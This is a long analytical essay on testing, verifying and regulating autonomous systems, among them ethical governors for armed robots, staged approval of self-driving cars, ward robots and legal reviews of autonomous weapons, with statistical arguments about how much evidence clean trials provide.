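- They can combine information from more sources, and do it faster.
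- They could report violations by anyone on the battlefield, and their presence might discourage some.

He supports the comparison with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of the soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not commit to reporting a comrade who had hurt or killed an innocent civilian.

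These figures show how badly soldiers can behave, but comparing soldiers with robots also requires an error rate for robots, which Arkin does not have. Robots would probably make different mistakes. A robot that never takes revenge could still kill a family because it misread a camera image. Some causes of war crimes on Arkin's list, such as unclear orders and pressure for a high body count, come from commanders, so replacing the soldiers would not remove them.

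In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin calls his own research "baby-steps" and says that robots will outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily". If they ever do, he thinks there may be a moral duty to use them. He supports a moratorium until the robots meet international standards, while many of his critics want a ban. One critic, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, writes in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, though he still considers such targeting unethical.

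### Laws that are hard to turn into formulas

Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, accepts that lawful robots might be better than unlawful soldiers, but argues in *LAWS and the Law* (2024) that following the laws of war is much harder than it looks, for three reasons.

First, laws contain very different kinds of rules. Some are as concrete as a computer instruction, and others are almost as general as "treat people with respect". They may require, forbid or permit an action. "Do not fire outside this zone" fits easily into the governor's format, but a duty to take precautions doesn't, because it doesn't specify which precautions to take.

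Second, important words depend on context. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman points out that this rule can be very restrictive or very permissive, depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is. Sharkey and Suchman (2013) raise the same problem about "combatant" in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*. The 1949 convention relies on common sense to identify civilians, and the 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Neither gives a programmer a definition that a robot could apply to a man in ordinary clothes.

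Third, lawyers interpret each rule in the light of others. A 1907 treaty forbids killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination in wartime. Schieman also describes civilian vehicles that pick up the wounded but don't display the protective red cross or red crescent. Rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack them, partly because fighters use such vehicles to recover weapons. Yet some of them are doing the work that the emblem exists to protect. A governor that tests each formula separately can't weigh these considerations, and can only apply whatever balance someone has already written into the formulas.

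Proportionality raises the same difficulty. Sharkey and Suchman distinguish the easy problem of choosing and aiming a weapon to limit the damage from the hard problem of deciding whether the military advantage justifies any civilian deaths. The governor's search addresses the easy problem, but people answer the hard one in advance, when they fill in the table and rate the target from 1 to 5.

Arkin's main reply is that armed robots do not need all of the law of war. He told Weng that his group never tried to encode all of it, and that the robots should have only narrow missions, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would limit them to intense fighting between states and keep them out of counterinsurgency, where fighters mix with civilians. For a narrow mission, lawyers could settle many questions of interpretation beforehand.

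This answers the first and third objections well, but the second less well. Even a narrow task like clearing a building may involve deciding in a second or two whether someone in a dark room is surrendering. In 2013, Arkin himself listed recognising people who are out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges" still to solve.

His other reply is that the robot should refuse to fire by default, holding fire whenever its target identification is uncertain or no order requires an attack. This protects civilians better than a rule that lets a frightened soldier shoot first. But if the robot is supposed to defend soldiers under attack, they may die while it holds fire. Refusal also depends on the robot detecting its own uncertainty.

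### A correct governor with the wrong target

Even perfect rules give wrong verdicts if the robot misidentifies people. In Arkin's design, the robot's perception software must supply a certainty for each target, and the governor compares it with a threshold that people set before the mission. Arkin's group acknowledged that the design assumes accurate identification will eventually be possible in battle.

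Suppose a robot's software recognises 95% of combatants correctly and mistakes 5% of civilians for combatants. In a town with 20 combatants and 380 civilians, it would label 19 combatants and 19 civilians as combatants. Even if the governor then applied every rule correctly, half of the people it treated as combatants would be civilians. On a battlefield with 380 combatants and 20 civilians, the same software would label 361 combatants and one civilian as combatants.

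The example supports Arkin's restriction to battles between states, since the same robot is far more dangerous in the town. But no proof about the governor would show this difference, because the rules and software are the same in both places. Somebody has to know what kind of place the robot is in and notice if civilians arrive.

Sharkey and Suchman illustrate the problem with the Israeli Harpy, an existing weapon that searches for radar signals, compares them with a database and attacks any radar that is not friendly. It cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a hospital. Sharkey and Suchman also doubted in 2013 that robots would manage more than limited visual discrimination within 50 years. That looks too pessimistic after the breakthroughs in image recognition that Schieman mentions, but a better camera would not determine who counts as a civilian.

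### Learned risk scores

Schieman considers another answer to his objections, that a robot might not need to follow written laws if it learns from examples to behave as they require. He has some sympathy for this, and language models have since become much better at interpreting words like "reasonable" in context. But he worries that a learned rule may only resemble the real one. The law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians in every case, while a trained system might learn to avoid them in nearly every case it has seen. Nobody can confirm which of these rules the system has learned without being able to read what it learned.

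Some researchers now combine learned judgements with written rules. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, describe a governor for civilian robot arms. ("Neuro-symbolic" means that it joins a neural network to explicit rules.) It works as follows:

1. A small language model, trained on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, reads a description of the robot's task.
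2. The model gives a probability that the task is unsafe, p, and a probability that it is safe, 1 − p.
3. The governor calculates a risk score, R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V. U is 1 minus the larger of the two probabilities, and V is their variance.
4. If R is below a threshold, the robot does the task. Otherwise, it moves to a safe position.

U is meant to make the governor more careful when the model's output is uncertain. But V is largest when the output is most certain, so the two terms partly cancel out. With only two probabilities, R always rises as p rises, so comparing R with a threshold is in effect applying a single cut-off to p, which comes from the language model.

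That opinion was right about 73% of the time. The model correctly classified 1,173 acceptable and 866 unsafe descriptions. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable ones and missed 419 unsafe ones, about a third of all the unsafe descriptions. A lower threshold would catch more unsafe descriptions but would also stop more harmless tasks. The model was also overfitting, since its errors on new examples grew while its errors on the training examples shrank.

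The paper lists formal compliance conditions among its contributions, but the only rule it sets out is the threshold. An engineer could easily prove that the arm moves to a safe position whenever R reaches the threshold. But people care about whether R reaches the threshold every time a task is dangerous, and the model failed to recognise some unsafe tasks in the tests. The governor also scores a written description rather than the scene, so "Hand the patient a cup" gets the same score whether or not the patient's face is in the way.

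Arkin's governor also compares a number with a threshold, but its number concerns a fact, such as whether the target is a combatant. Written rules, which people can inspect and verify, then determine what follows from that fact. In the 2026 design, the learned number is the ethical verdict itself, which leaves very little that can be proved. A designer who wants both flexibility and proof could let a learned model supply facts or add reasons to refuse, while written prohibitions can still block any action. Engineers could then verify the written part, but they would still have to measure the learned part's errors in trials under the robot's working conditions.

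## Staged approval of self-driving vehicles, on the model of drug trials

Two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, Alex John London and David Danks, want regulators to approve self-driving vehicles in steps, much as they approve drugs. They first made the case in a 2017 article, which Rea summarises in *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process*. Vehicles would begin with "pre-clinical" trials in simulation, then drive on a few real roads with trained human "co-pilots". After that they would operate under permits, with restrictions that ease as they meet performance goals. *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018) gives the details. The scheme is also useful for ethical reasoners, because a proof about a reasoner does not show whether its assumptions hold where people use the reasoner.

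### Why a braking test is not enough

Governments have traditionally approved vehicles and drivers separately. Vehicles must meet performance standards, such as those for braking. Drivers take a test on the rules of the road and drive a simple course. Examiners assume that a person who passes can cope with most other roads, but they can't safely assume the same about software.

The US Department of Transportation suggested in 2016 that it could extend its approach for vehicles to automated driving by adding new measurements and thresholds. London and Danks object that a performance standard makes sense only if someone has already specified the conditions of use. With cruise control, the driver judges whether the road and traffic allow a steady speed. A self-driving car has to assess the conditions itself, for example by recognising that it has reached a school crossing or a closed lane, and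 choose the right behaviour there.

To set a pass mark, a regulator would need to know whether the list of situations the car may meet is complete, which features identify each situation, and whether those features differ between cities. It would also need to know whether the sensors can detect these features in all weather, and how quickly the car can recover after misreading a situation. London and Danks doubt that a standard for recognising contexts is possible. Their doubt seems too strong for situations that people can list, since a regulator could require cars to recognise standard cones and signs on a test track. But a car could pass every such test and still fail in a situation that nobody thought to list.

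### The same truck with a different job

London and Danks want regulators to approve an "ensemble" that includes the hardware, the software, and the conditions in which the developers expect the vehicle to work. Those conditions cover the places where the vehicle will drive, how much those places vary, and what it should do in each situation.

For example, a delivery truck might carry packages from an airport to a few depots along controlled roads. If its owner then wants it to deliver to any address in a city, the truck becomes part of a different ensemble, even if its hardware and software haven't changed. It will meet more kinds of situation, and the evidence from the depot routes has little bearing on them.

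For a robot with an ethical reasoner, the ensemble would also include the ethical code and the assumptions behind any proof. If the robot's code lists only adult doses, moving the robot to a children's ward would therefore create a new ensemble.

### From simulation to the open road

The scheme has three stages of testing, followed by monitoring:

| Stage | What happens | What opens the next stage |
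|---|---|---|
| Early-phase testing | Developers use simulations and closed sites, and vary the conditions to find out where the vehicle fails. | They can tell the regulator what is in the ensemble, when it works and when it is likely to fail. |
| Transitional testing | The vehicle drives on real roads under close monitoring, first in ideal conditions and then in harder ones. | The developers believe, and the regulator agrees, that it can operate independently in the intended conditions. |
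| Confirmatory testing | The vehicle drives in uncontrolled conditions. At first, trained engineers supervise it and log every intervention. | It meets the benchmarks for a context, such as a tolerable accident rate or a number of hours without intervention. |
| Monitoring | The developers keep supplying performance data. | The regulator can demand changes at any time. |

Early-phase testing may lead developers to change the vehicle's operating conditions as well as the vehicle itself. If the depot truck meets a closed road, they can either teach it to navigate detours or restrict it to routes where it will not need them.

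London and Danks want developers to design transitional tests that put the vehicle in particular situations, rather than only putting it on the road and recording what happens. They consider a claim like "accident-free for two million miles" relatively uninformative because it leaves out where the vehicle drove.

A change to any part of the ensemble calls for a new evaluation. If engineers fix a fault during confirmatory testing, for instance, the vehicle will often need more confirmatory or transitional testing to show that the fix works. Approval covers only the contexts in which the ensemble met its benchmarks.

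London and Danks don't specify the number of hours or accidents for the benchmarks. They leave this to the regulator, which would consult the public and could compel companies to disclose their data in confidence. They also don't clearly separate testing from monitoring, because they compare confirmatory testing to the period when doctors already prescribe a drug.

### California's permits

California already uses a staged system. In April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted stricter rules, outlined in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company also needs a safety case, a structured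 argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The previous rules, in force in 2025, required companies to report test miles and collisions but set no minimum mileage. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The regulations themselves, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tie each permit to an operational domain. The company must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the approved area. It must also list common conditions that the vehicles cannot handle reliably, which might include fog, snow or construction zones, and explain how they will react to them. An ordinary vehicle needs a new approval and at least 25,000 more test miles before the company can make any of these changes:

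- Operate in a new area or on a new type of road.
- Raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour.
- Change the days or hours of operation.
- Remove a condition, such as fog, from the list of restrictions.
- Add a different make or model of vehicle.
- Change the level of automation.

This is close to approving an ensemble, but the list doesn't include new driving software, which London and Danks would also want the regulator to evaluate. A strict version of their rule could be unworkable for a company that updates its software every few weeks, though each update does make the car slightly different from the one that drove the test miles.

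The DMV can also shrink an operational domain. It can limit the number of vehicles and where, when and in what weather they drive, or require a human in the car. In November 2026 it did this to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas.

Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May. In June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times, and it later resumed the rides. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

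On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covers both its deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so its freeway service has in effect returned to an earlier stage of approval. To have the ban lifted, the company must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

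Waymo points out that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both statements can be true, but they don't address the DMV's complaint, which is about particular situations rather than average safety per mile.

The case also points to a weakness of operational domains. A car can stay within a permitted area by comparing its position with a map, but restrictions on conditions work only if the car recognises those conditions. For example, a car whose permit excluded construction zones could still enter one that it failed to notice.

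Britain opened a legal route to driverless taxis in May 2026, but it was still unused in September. London's first robotaxi service, which runs Wayve's cars on the Uber network, uses private-hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a ward robot makes n drug decisions without a mistake. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above:

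1. If the robot fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. If the failure rate were any higher, a clean record this long would happen less than 5% of the time.
3. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the answer is about 3/n.

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the robot would need about 4,700 trials.

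The trials have to be independent and representative of actual use. Giving a deterministic reasoner the same patient record 3,000 times counts as only one trial. The count also has to start again in a new context, unless there is good reason to think the change makes no difference. If a robot has 2,900 clean trials on an adult ward and 100 on a children's ward, the overall bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but the bound for the children's ward alone is about 3%.

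Mileage totals have the same problem. Suppose a car meets a closed work zone once every 10,000 miles, or about five times in 50,000 miles. If it handles all five correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in work zones is still about 45%. (This figure comes from the full formula because the shortcut 3/n is too rough for such a small n.) Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 by ordinary driving would take about 30 million miles.

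Trials alone cannot practically establish the probability of very rare events. According to Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, aviation typically requires the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this by trials would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

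Developers can stage rare events. A test track with movable barriers could put a car through 3,000 work zones in a few months, although staged work zones may be tidier than real ones. Proofs also help, because they cover rare combinations of facts as thoroughly as common ones. But a hazard nobody thought of may be missing from both the proof and the test track, which is a good reason to keep the first deployments small and slow.

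### Trials for an ethical reasoner

A proof can make trials more efficient by reducing what engineers need to test. Suppose they have proved that a ward robot's verdicts always follow from its inputs and its ethical code. As long as the software runs as the proof assumes, a wrong verdict must come from a wrong fact, a missing option or a bad rule, so the trials can concentrate on those.

Some of the trials can then be quick. A hospital can test whether the scanner identifies patients correctly by scanning 3,000 wristbands, without waiting for 3,000 difficult drug decisions. Bad rules take longer to find because people have to say whether they agree with the robot's verdicts in real cases.

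London and Danks's stages could be adapted to such a robot like this:

| Stage | Place and task | Speed | Human control | If the reasoner finds no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-phase | Simulation, then an empty ward with actors | Varied on purpose | Engineers can stop the robot. | Engineers study the case and add it to the tests. |
| Transitional | One adult ward by day, routine drugs only | Slow walk | A nurse approves each action. | The robot stops and the nurse takes over. |
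| Confirmatory | The same ward and drugs, then nights as well | Normal walk | The robot acts unless a nurse vetoes it. | The robot stops and calls a nurse. |
| After approval | Only the wards, hours and drugs in the trials | Normal walk | The robot acts and reports what it did. | The robot stops, calls a nurse and logs the case for review. |

The levels of human control come from PACT, a scale that Fisher and colleagues describe as widely used in aerospace. It runs from 0, where the human does everything except the physical operation, to 5, where the machine acts alone.

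While a nurse approves every action, few mistakes will reach a patient, so the trial should count wrong proposals as well as injuries. It should also test the nurse's attention, because someone who has approved hundreds of good proposals may approve a bad one without reading it.

Stopping is safe only if someone else can take over in time, so early trials should avoid urgent tasks like R2's pain relief unless a nurse is close by. The nurse's response time is then part of the ensemble, so a hospital that cuts its night staff has changed the conditions of approval.

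Logs can show which assumption failed if the robot records its facts, options, rules and verdict each time. If a nurse vetoes a dose because the robot has the wrong patient, a fact was wrong. If the nurse would have phoned the pharmacist and that wasn't among the robot's options, an option was missing. If the facts and options were right and the nurse still disagrees, the rule or the nurse may be wrong. If the recorded verdict doesn't follow from the recorded inputs, the running software isn't behaving like the program in the proof.

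California's rules require a simpler kind of log. Each car must store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. Companies must also report hard braking and cars that get stuck. These reports help with close calls, but a car that enters a work zone smoothly and hits nothing may not trigger either requirement.

### Checking again after approval

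While it works, a robot could also detect when it is leaving, or about to leave, the limits its regulator approved, and act to stop the problem getting worse. Fisher and colleagues call this self-certification, though they don't expect the robot to renew its own certificate.

The design gives the robot a "self model", which describes what each component should do, and a "safety model", which contains the limits and assumptions from the robot's certification. Small programs called run-time monitors compare both models with what is happening. For example, a sensor that should report 20 times a second but reports only 10 times is probably faulty.

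In Fisher and colleagues' main example, a drone must send its flight status to its operator at least once a second. In the self model, the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, the monitor concludes that the drone cannot send and reports a safety failure. This doesn't follow, because the damaged antenna may have lost only the ability to receive. The drone's agent does investigate further, though, and may find that the drone can still send. If it can't, the agent can look for another way to continue or make an emergency landing.

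The mistake would cause only a false alarm here, but it shows that monitors need verification too, which is usually easier than verifying the whole robot because monitors are simpler. Fisher and colleagues planned to write the monitors by hand because safety cases are large, informal documents. They also acknowledge that a badly calibrated sensor, which reports on time but gives wrong readings, is harder to detect. A monitor that relies on the same camera as the rest of the robot may miss the same closed road.

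*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes starting ethical verification much earlier and continuing it throughout an AI system's development. It builds on Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion of educating a "child machine" instead of programming an adult one. People write down ethical properties, such as "never endanger human life", and rank them or mark them as strict. A program then ranks the system's possible actions by their violations of these properties, much as the pilotless aircraft's agent did. The results are used in further training, either as good and bad examples or as harder training on the cases that caused problems.

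The program reports a case as underdetermined if two actions violate the same number of properties at every level. Drechsler and Plump think a higher layer of the system could then ask a person, add a property or choose on non-ethical grounds. The last option matters in practice because a ward robot faces an underdetermined choice whenever it can reach a patient by either of two equally harmless corridors, and suspending it every time would make no sense.

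So far they have built the comparison program and tried it on scenarios that people described by hand, but have not trained a system with it. They accept that the guarantee depends on the system's model of the world, and repeating the check doesn't change that. If the model wrongly labels a manipulative message as harmless, the check will approve it every time, and training may then teach the system to send more like it. Each round of training also changes the system, so the count of clean trials should start again.

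### Bystanders who never agreed

Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, people who share the road with a self-driving vehicle cannot give informed consent. London and Danks concede that their scheme experiments on these people to some extent, but they argue that some learning has to happen on real roads and that it is better to have a regulator who can adjust or stop the experiment on the public's behalf.

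This reply justifies supervision, but it doesn't resolve the lack of consent. California requires companies to tell local authorities which roads their vehicles will use, the starting date and the hours of operation. This notice is useful, but a cyclist on one of those roads still can't opt out. The lack of consent matters more here than it does with learner drivers, because a software fault can affect a whole fleet rather than one car. The best argument for stages is probably that they expose fewer people to the machine while its faults are least understood. In a hospital, staff can ask most patients for consent, but they would still need a policy for visitors and unconscious patients.

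London and Danks also admit that more testing and disclosure would slow some development. They consider this worthwhile, as with drugs, because customers cannot judge the risks and failures can kill. But they wrote that there was not yet enough real-world data to judge the claimed benefits of self-driving vehicles, so they could not know how much harm a delay would do. If Waymo's 95% figure is right, keeping its cars off a road where they perform that well increases the number of serious crashes, because people drive there instead. The figure is an average over the driving its cars have already done, though, so it does not show that they would do as well in a new context.

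London and Danks expect political resistance, because the costs would fall on a few companies while the benefits would be spread across the public. They also worry that the industry might capture its regulator. But careful developers have a reason to support the scheme, since it would keep out cheaper, less reliable vehicles whose accidents could make people distrust all self-driving cars.

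## Testing and limiting autonomous weapons

No outside body can withdraw a country's weapons from use in the way that California's regulator can take a company's cars off the freeway, so the armed forces that want a weapon usually also judge whether it is fit to use. That judgement is harder for an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Reviewers therefore have to assess in advance some decisions that soldiers used to make in battle.

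### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to review its new weapons. While a state is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a weapon, it must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The review covers the use the state expects to make of the weapon, not every possible misuse.

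Lawyers reviewing a rifle mainly ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether a soldier can aim it at a particular target. The soldier decides later whom to shoot. With an autonomous weapon, software makes part of that decision, so the lawyers also need to know how often it misclassifies a bus as a troop carrier, and in what conditions. They need test results to learn this, because a blueprint doesn't show it.

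Article 36 doesn't specify what those tests should be. Each state judges its own weapons and need not publish the result. Some military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, have never joined the protocol. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, and discloses its review process but not the individual reviews. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told other governments in September 2026 that it would conduct reviews only in line with its own obligations, and it rejected any duty to share source code or training data.

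Reviewers must also decide what counts as the weapon. On 4 September, government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, agreed on a working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. It covers any combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results and without an operator's intervention. The chair recorded that the definition applies to systems based on what they can do, rather than what their makers designed them to do.

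Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that under this wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The chair thought the new wording meant the same. Sari doubts this, because modern forces link sensors, analysis software and launchers in networks, and the sensor that finds the target may change from one attack to the next. Under the new wording, equipment that is not itself a weapon might need an Article 36 review because it could feed data to one.

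London and Danks would have a regulator approve the ensemble, but in a military network the ensemble could change during a mission. For example, six sensors, three analysis programs and four launchers can form 72 chains with one of each. Testing the thirteen parts separately would not show how every chain behaves.

### Testing and senior approval in the United States

The main American rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten by the Biden administration in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before a weapon enters service, tests must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further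 instructions. If the system later changes, including through machine learning, engineers must test it again.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's top policy official and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first decision and the head of acquisition for the second. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

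The directive sets no maximum error rate, so the officials who sign must decide how much evidence is enough. It is only a departmental policy, which a later administration can replace. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua story based on Washington Post reporting. As of late September, the 2023 text was still the latest public version. Tan adds that several of its provisions resemble safeguards that American diplomats had just helped remove from a UN text, which suggests that the rewritten directive may be looser.

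### Testing for as long as the weapon is in use

In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), the lawyer Milton Regan and the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argue that states have a moral duty to test such weapons. They start from the just war tradition, which asks when it is right to go to war and how to fight justly. They argue that careless preparation makes states more likely to go to war wrongly and to fight unjustly. A weapon that misclassifies what it detects could help start a war during a border incident or kill civilians on a street.

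Their subject extends beyond autonomous weapons to any weapon that uses machine learning in targeting, even if a person makes the final decision, because the software's advice shapes what that person believes. Unlike Arkin's governor, most of these weapons have no written ethical code that engineers could verify. Their behaviour comes from training, so evidence about it has to come mostly from trials.

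Regan and Davidovic see several obstacles. These systems tend to be "brittle", meaning they work in the conditions they were built for but may fail badly elsewhere. Operators may not notice such failures, and the software may be unable to explain its advice in terms they understand. The number of situations to test is immense. Regan and Davidovic therefore accept some risk of failure, as long as the weapon fails "gracefully", without causing harm or endangering the wider operation.

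Davidovic and Regan's longer report, *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, adds that it is hard to decide what to test. The same image-recognition program might steer a tank around obstacles or help choose its targets, and a mistake in choosing targets is much worse. Performance also depends on how the screen presents the program's output and how well the operator knows the program's weaknesses. The Pentagon's Joint AI Center therefore proposed four kinds of test: the algorithm alone, the algorithm with its human users, the integrated system, and the whole system with real users in realistic scenarios.

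Regan and Davidovic want this testing to continue after the weapon enters service. New surroundings may call for new tests, and so may software changes, since enough small changes can amount to a new weapon, and somebody has to decide when they do. Regan and Davidovic admit that a "new" environment is difficult to define. For example, a desert may look much the same to a general in summer and winter, even though its infrared images are very different.

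For the first deployments, Davidovic and Regan borrow two ideas from a 2021 report by Wojton and colleagues. One is graded autonomy, in which the military gradually lets a system do riskier tasks unsupervised, as hospitals do with junior doctors. The other is limited capability fielding, in which the military certifies only some of a system's functions at first and keeps testing the rest. Davidovic and Regan also want clearly defined "operational envelopes", similar to the operational domains of self-driving cars.

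A navy could apply all of this to a ship's defensive gun. It might first certify the gun only for use against incoming missiles on the open sea, with an operator approving each burst. After enough good results, the navy could let the gun fire unless the operator stopped it. It would keep small boats off the gun's target list until separate tests showed that the gun could tell an attacker from a fishing boat.

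Testers should also compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job. Regan and Davidovic are right to include this comparison, because an error rate means little by itself. It might favour the machine for intercepting missiles and the human for guarding a checkpoint.

### Where the comparison with civilian trials weakens

This scheme resembles the staged approval of drugs and self-driving cars, except that enemies will study a weapon's weaknesses in order to exploit them. Suppose a weapon misidentifies only vehicles with a certain pattern on the roof, which one vehicle in 10,000 has. Tests on 3,000 randomly chosen vehicles would miss the fault about 74% of the time. If they missed it, the tests would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which is true for ordinary traffic. But an enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on every ambulance in a city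 to provoke an atrocity, or on every tank if the pattern made the weapon hold its fire.

Including people hired to fool the weapon in trials helps a great deal with tricks that the testers think of, and Directive 3000.09 requires realistic countermeasures. Short missions also help, since they give the enemy less time to learn. Neither measure restores the statistical guarantee, because testers cannot randomly sample tactics that an enemy has yet to devise.

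Test ranges also differ from battlefields. Davidovic and Regan say it is impossible to reproduce war's unpredictable conditions beforehand, so the training data can never fully represent them. Unlike a robotaxi fleet, which produces new evidence every day, a missile may sit in a warehouse for ten years and then see heavy use in a single week. Its makers never get the long period of supervised operation in which a car company finds its mistakes.

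The best reply is to choose tasks for which the test range closely resembles combat. Intercepting a missile over water fits fairly well, because there is little in the sky to confuse it with and physics limits how it can move. Searching a town for fighters is at the other extreme. This is a good argument for gradual deployment, but it also implies that some uses may never get past the first stage.

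Consent is a harder problem. Civilians in an enemy's city can't complain to the regulator or vote for a different government, as bystanders in a trial of self-driving cars at least can, and no army will tell them where it plans to test a new weapon. Armed forces could reply that civilians never consent to artillery either, and that a tested autonomous weapon might hurt fewer of them. But supporting that reply would require the error rates for robots that Arkin lacked, and without them it is safer to begin testing where there are no civilians.

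The civilian model also relies on someone who can stop the trial. Englert and colleagues proposed type approval with mandatory proofs, but for weapons the approving authority would presumably belong to the state that wanted them. After a strike goes wrong, the investigators may work for the same ministry as the people who fired, and the site may be behind enemy lines.

### Rivals who cannot see the software

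Even a state that wants to test properly may feel that it can't afford the time. Regan and Davidovic call this a security dilemma. One state's military investment makes others feel less safe, so they invest too, and everyone hurries. They think AI makes the dilemma worse for several reasons:

- Software determines what a weapon can do, and rivals can't see it from a satellite as they can see a missile silo.
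- AI changes so fast that an accurate estimate of a rival's abilities soon goes out of date.
- The same technology has many uses, so it is hard to know which ones a rival has chosen.
- States have little shared experience with these weapons on which to base an agreement.
- Machines that react faster than remotely controlled ones may seem to favour whoever strikes first.

They recommend that governments avoid boasting of a decisive advantage or declaring an "AI arms race". Governments could also commit publicly to testing, agree on definitions, and share general information about how they test weapons and shut down any that leave their permitted domain. Later they might let outsiders watch a system operate. Sharing could help an enemy build a better weapon, but an enemy with an unreliable weapon is dangerous too.

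The effect of sharing information about tests depends on what the rival states want. Suppose two states each need two more years to test their autonomous weapons. If each is willing to wait as long as the other does, they mainly lack trust, and good information could supply it. But each might prefer to field its weapons first whatever the other does, because a head start might win a war. In that case, knowing more about the other's tests won't slow either state down, and they would need an agreement with penalties.

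Information about software is also hard to trust. A state could show inspectors a safe program and load a dangerous one the next day. Public commitments can change too, as the order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days shows. Physical limits are more convincing because a rival can see that a gun is bolted to a ship, or work out that a drone carries fuel for only twenty minutes.

### Limits on place, time and target

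The CCW experts began drafting common rules in 2024. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their draft of 18 December 2025, would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. Under the testing clause, states should make sure commanders and operators understand what the weapon can and can't do, through training and through tests that include realistic simulations. Another clause closely follows Article 36, and another calls for a new review after any change that significantly affects targeting.

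The draft also lists ways to keep a weapon under human control. Formal verification suits some of them much better than others:

| What the draft asks for | What a proof or trial could establish | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on duration, area and number of attacks | A proof that the software stops attacking at each limit | An enemy feeds the weapon a false position. |
| No significant change to the mission without a human, including through machine learning | A proof that the software cannot alter its own mission settings | The original settings were wrong. |
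| A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or for it to disable itself | A proof that it obeys the command, and trials of the radio link | Jamming blocks the command. |
| Use only against military objects | Trials of how well it recognises them | Civilians are inside or nearby, or the enemy uses decoys. |

The limits on duration, area and number of attacks reduce the harm a weapon can do even if nobody has found its worst fault. A drone that may attack five times can make at most five wrongful attacks before someone reviews the results. But the limit has to cover the whole force, because 1,000 such drones with the same fault could make 5,000 wrongful attacks before anyone intervenes.

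Most of these measures are things states "should" do, whereas the draft flatly prohibits weapons that can't be used lawfully. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, told the experts it wanted negotiators to make the clauses on review and testing legally binding.

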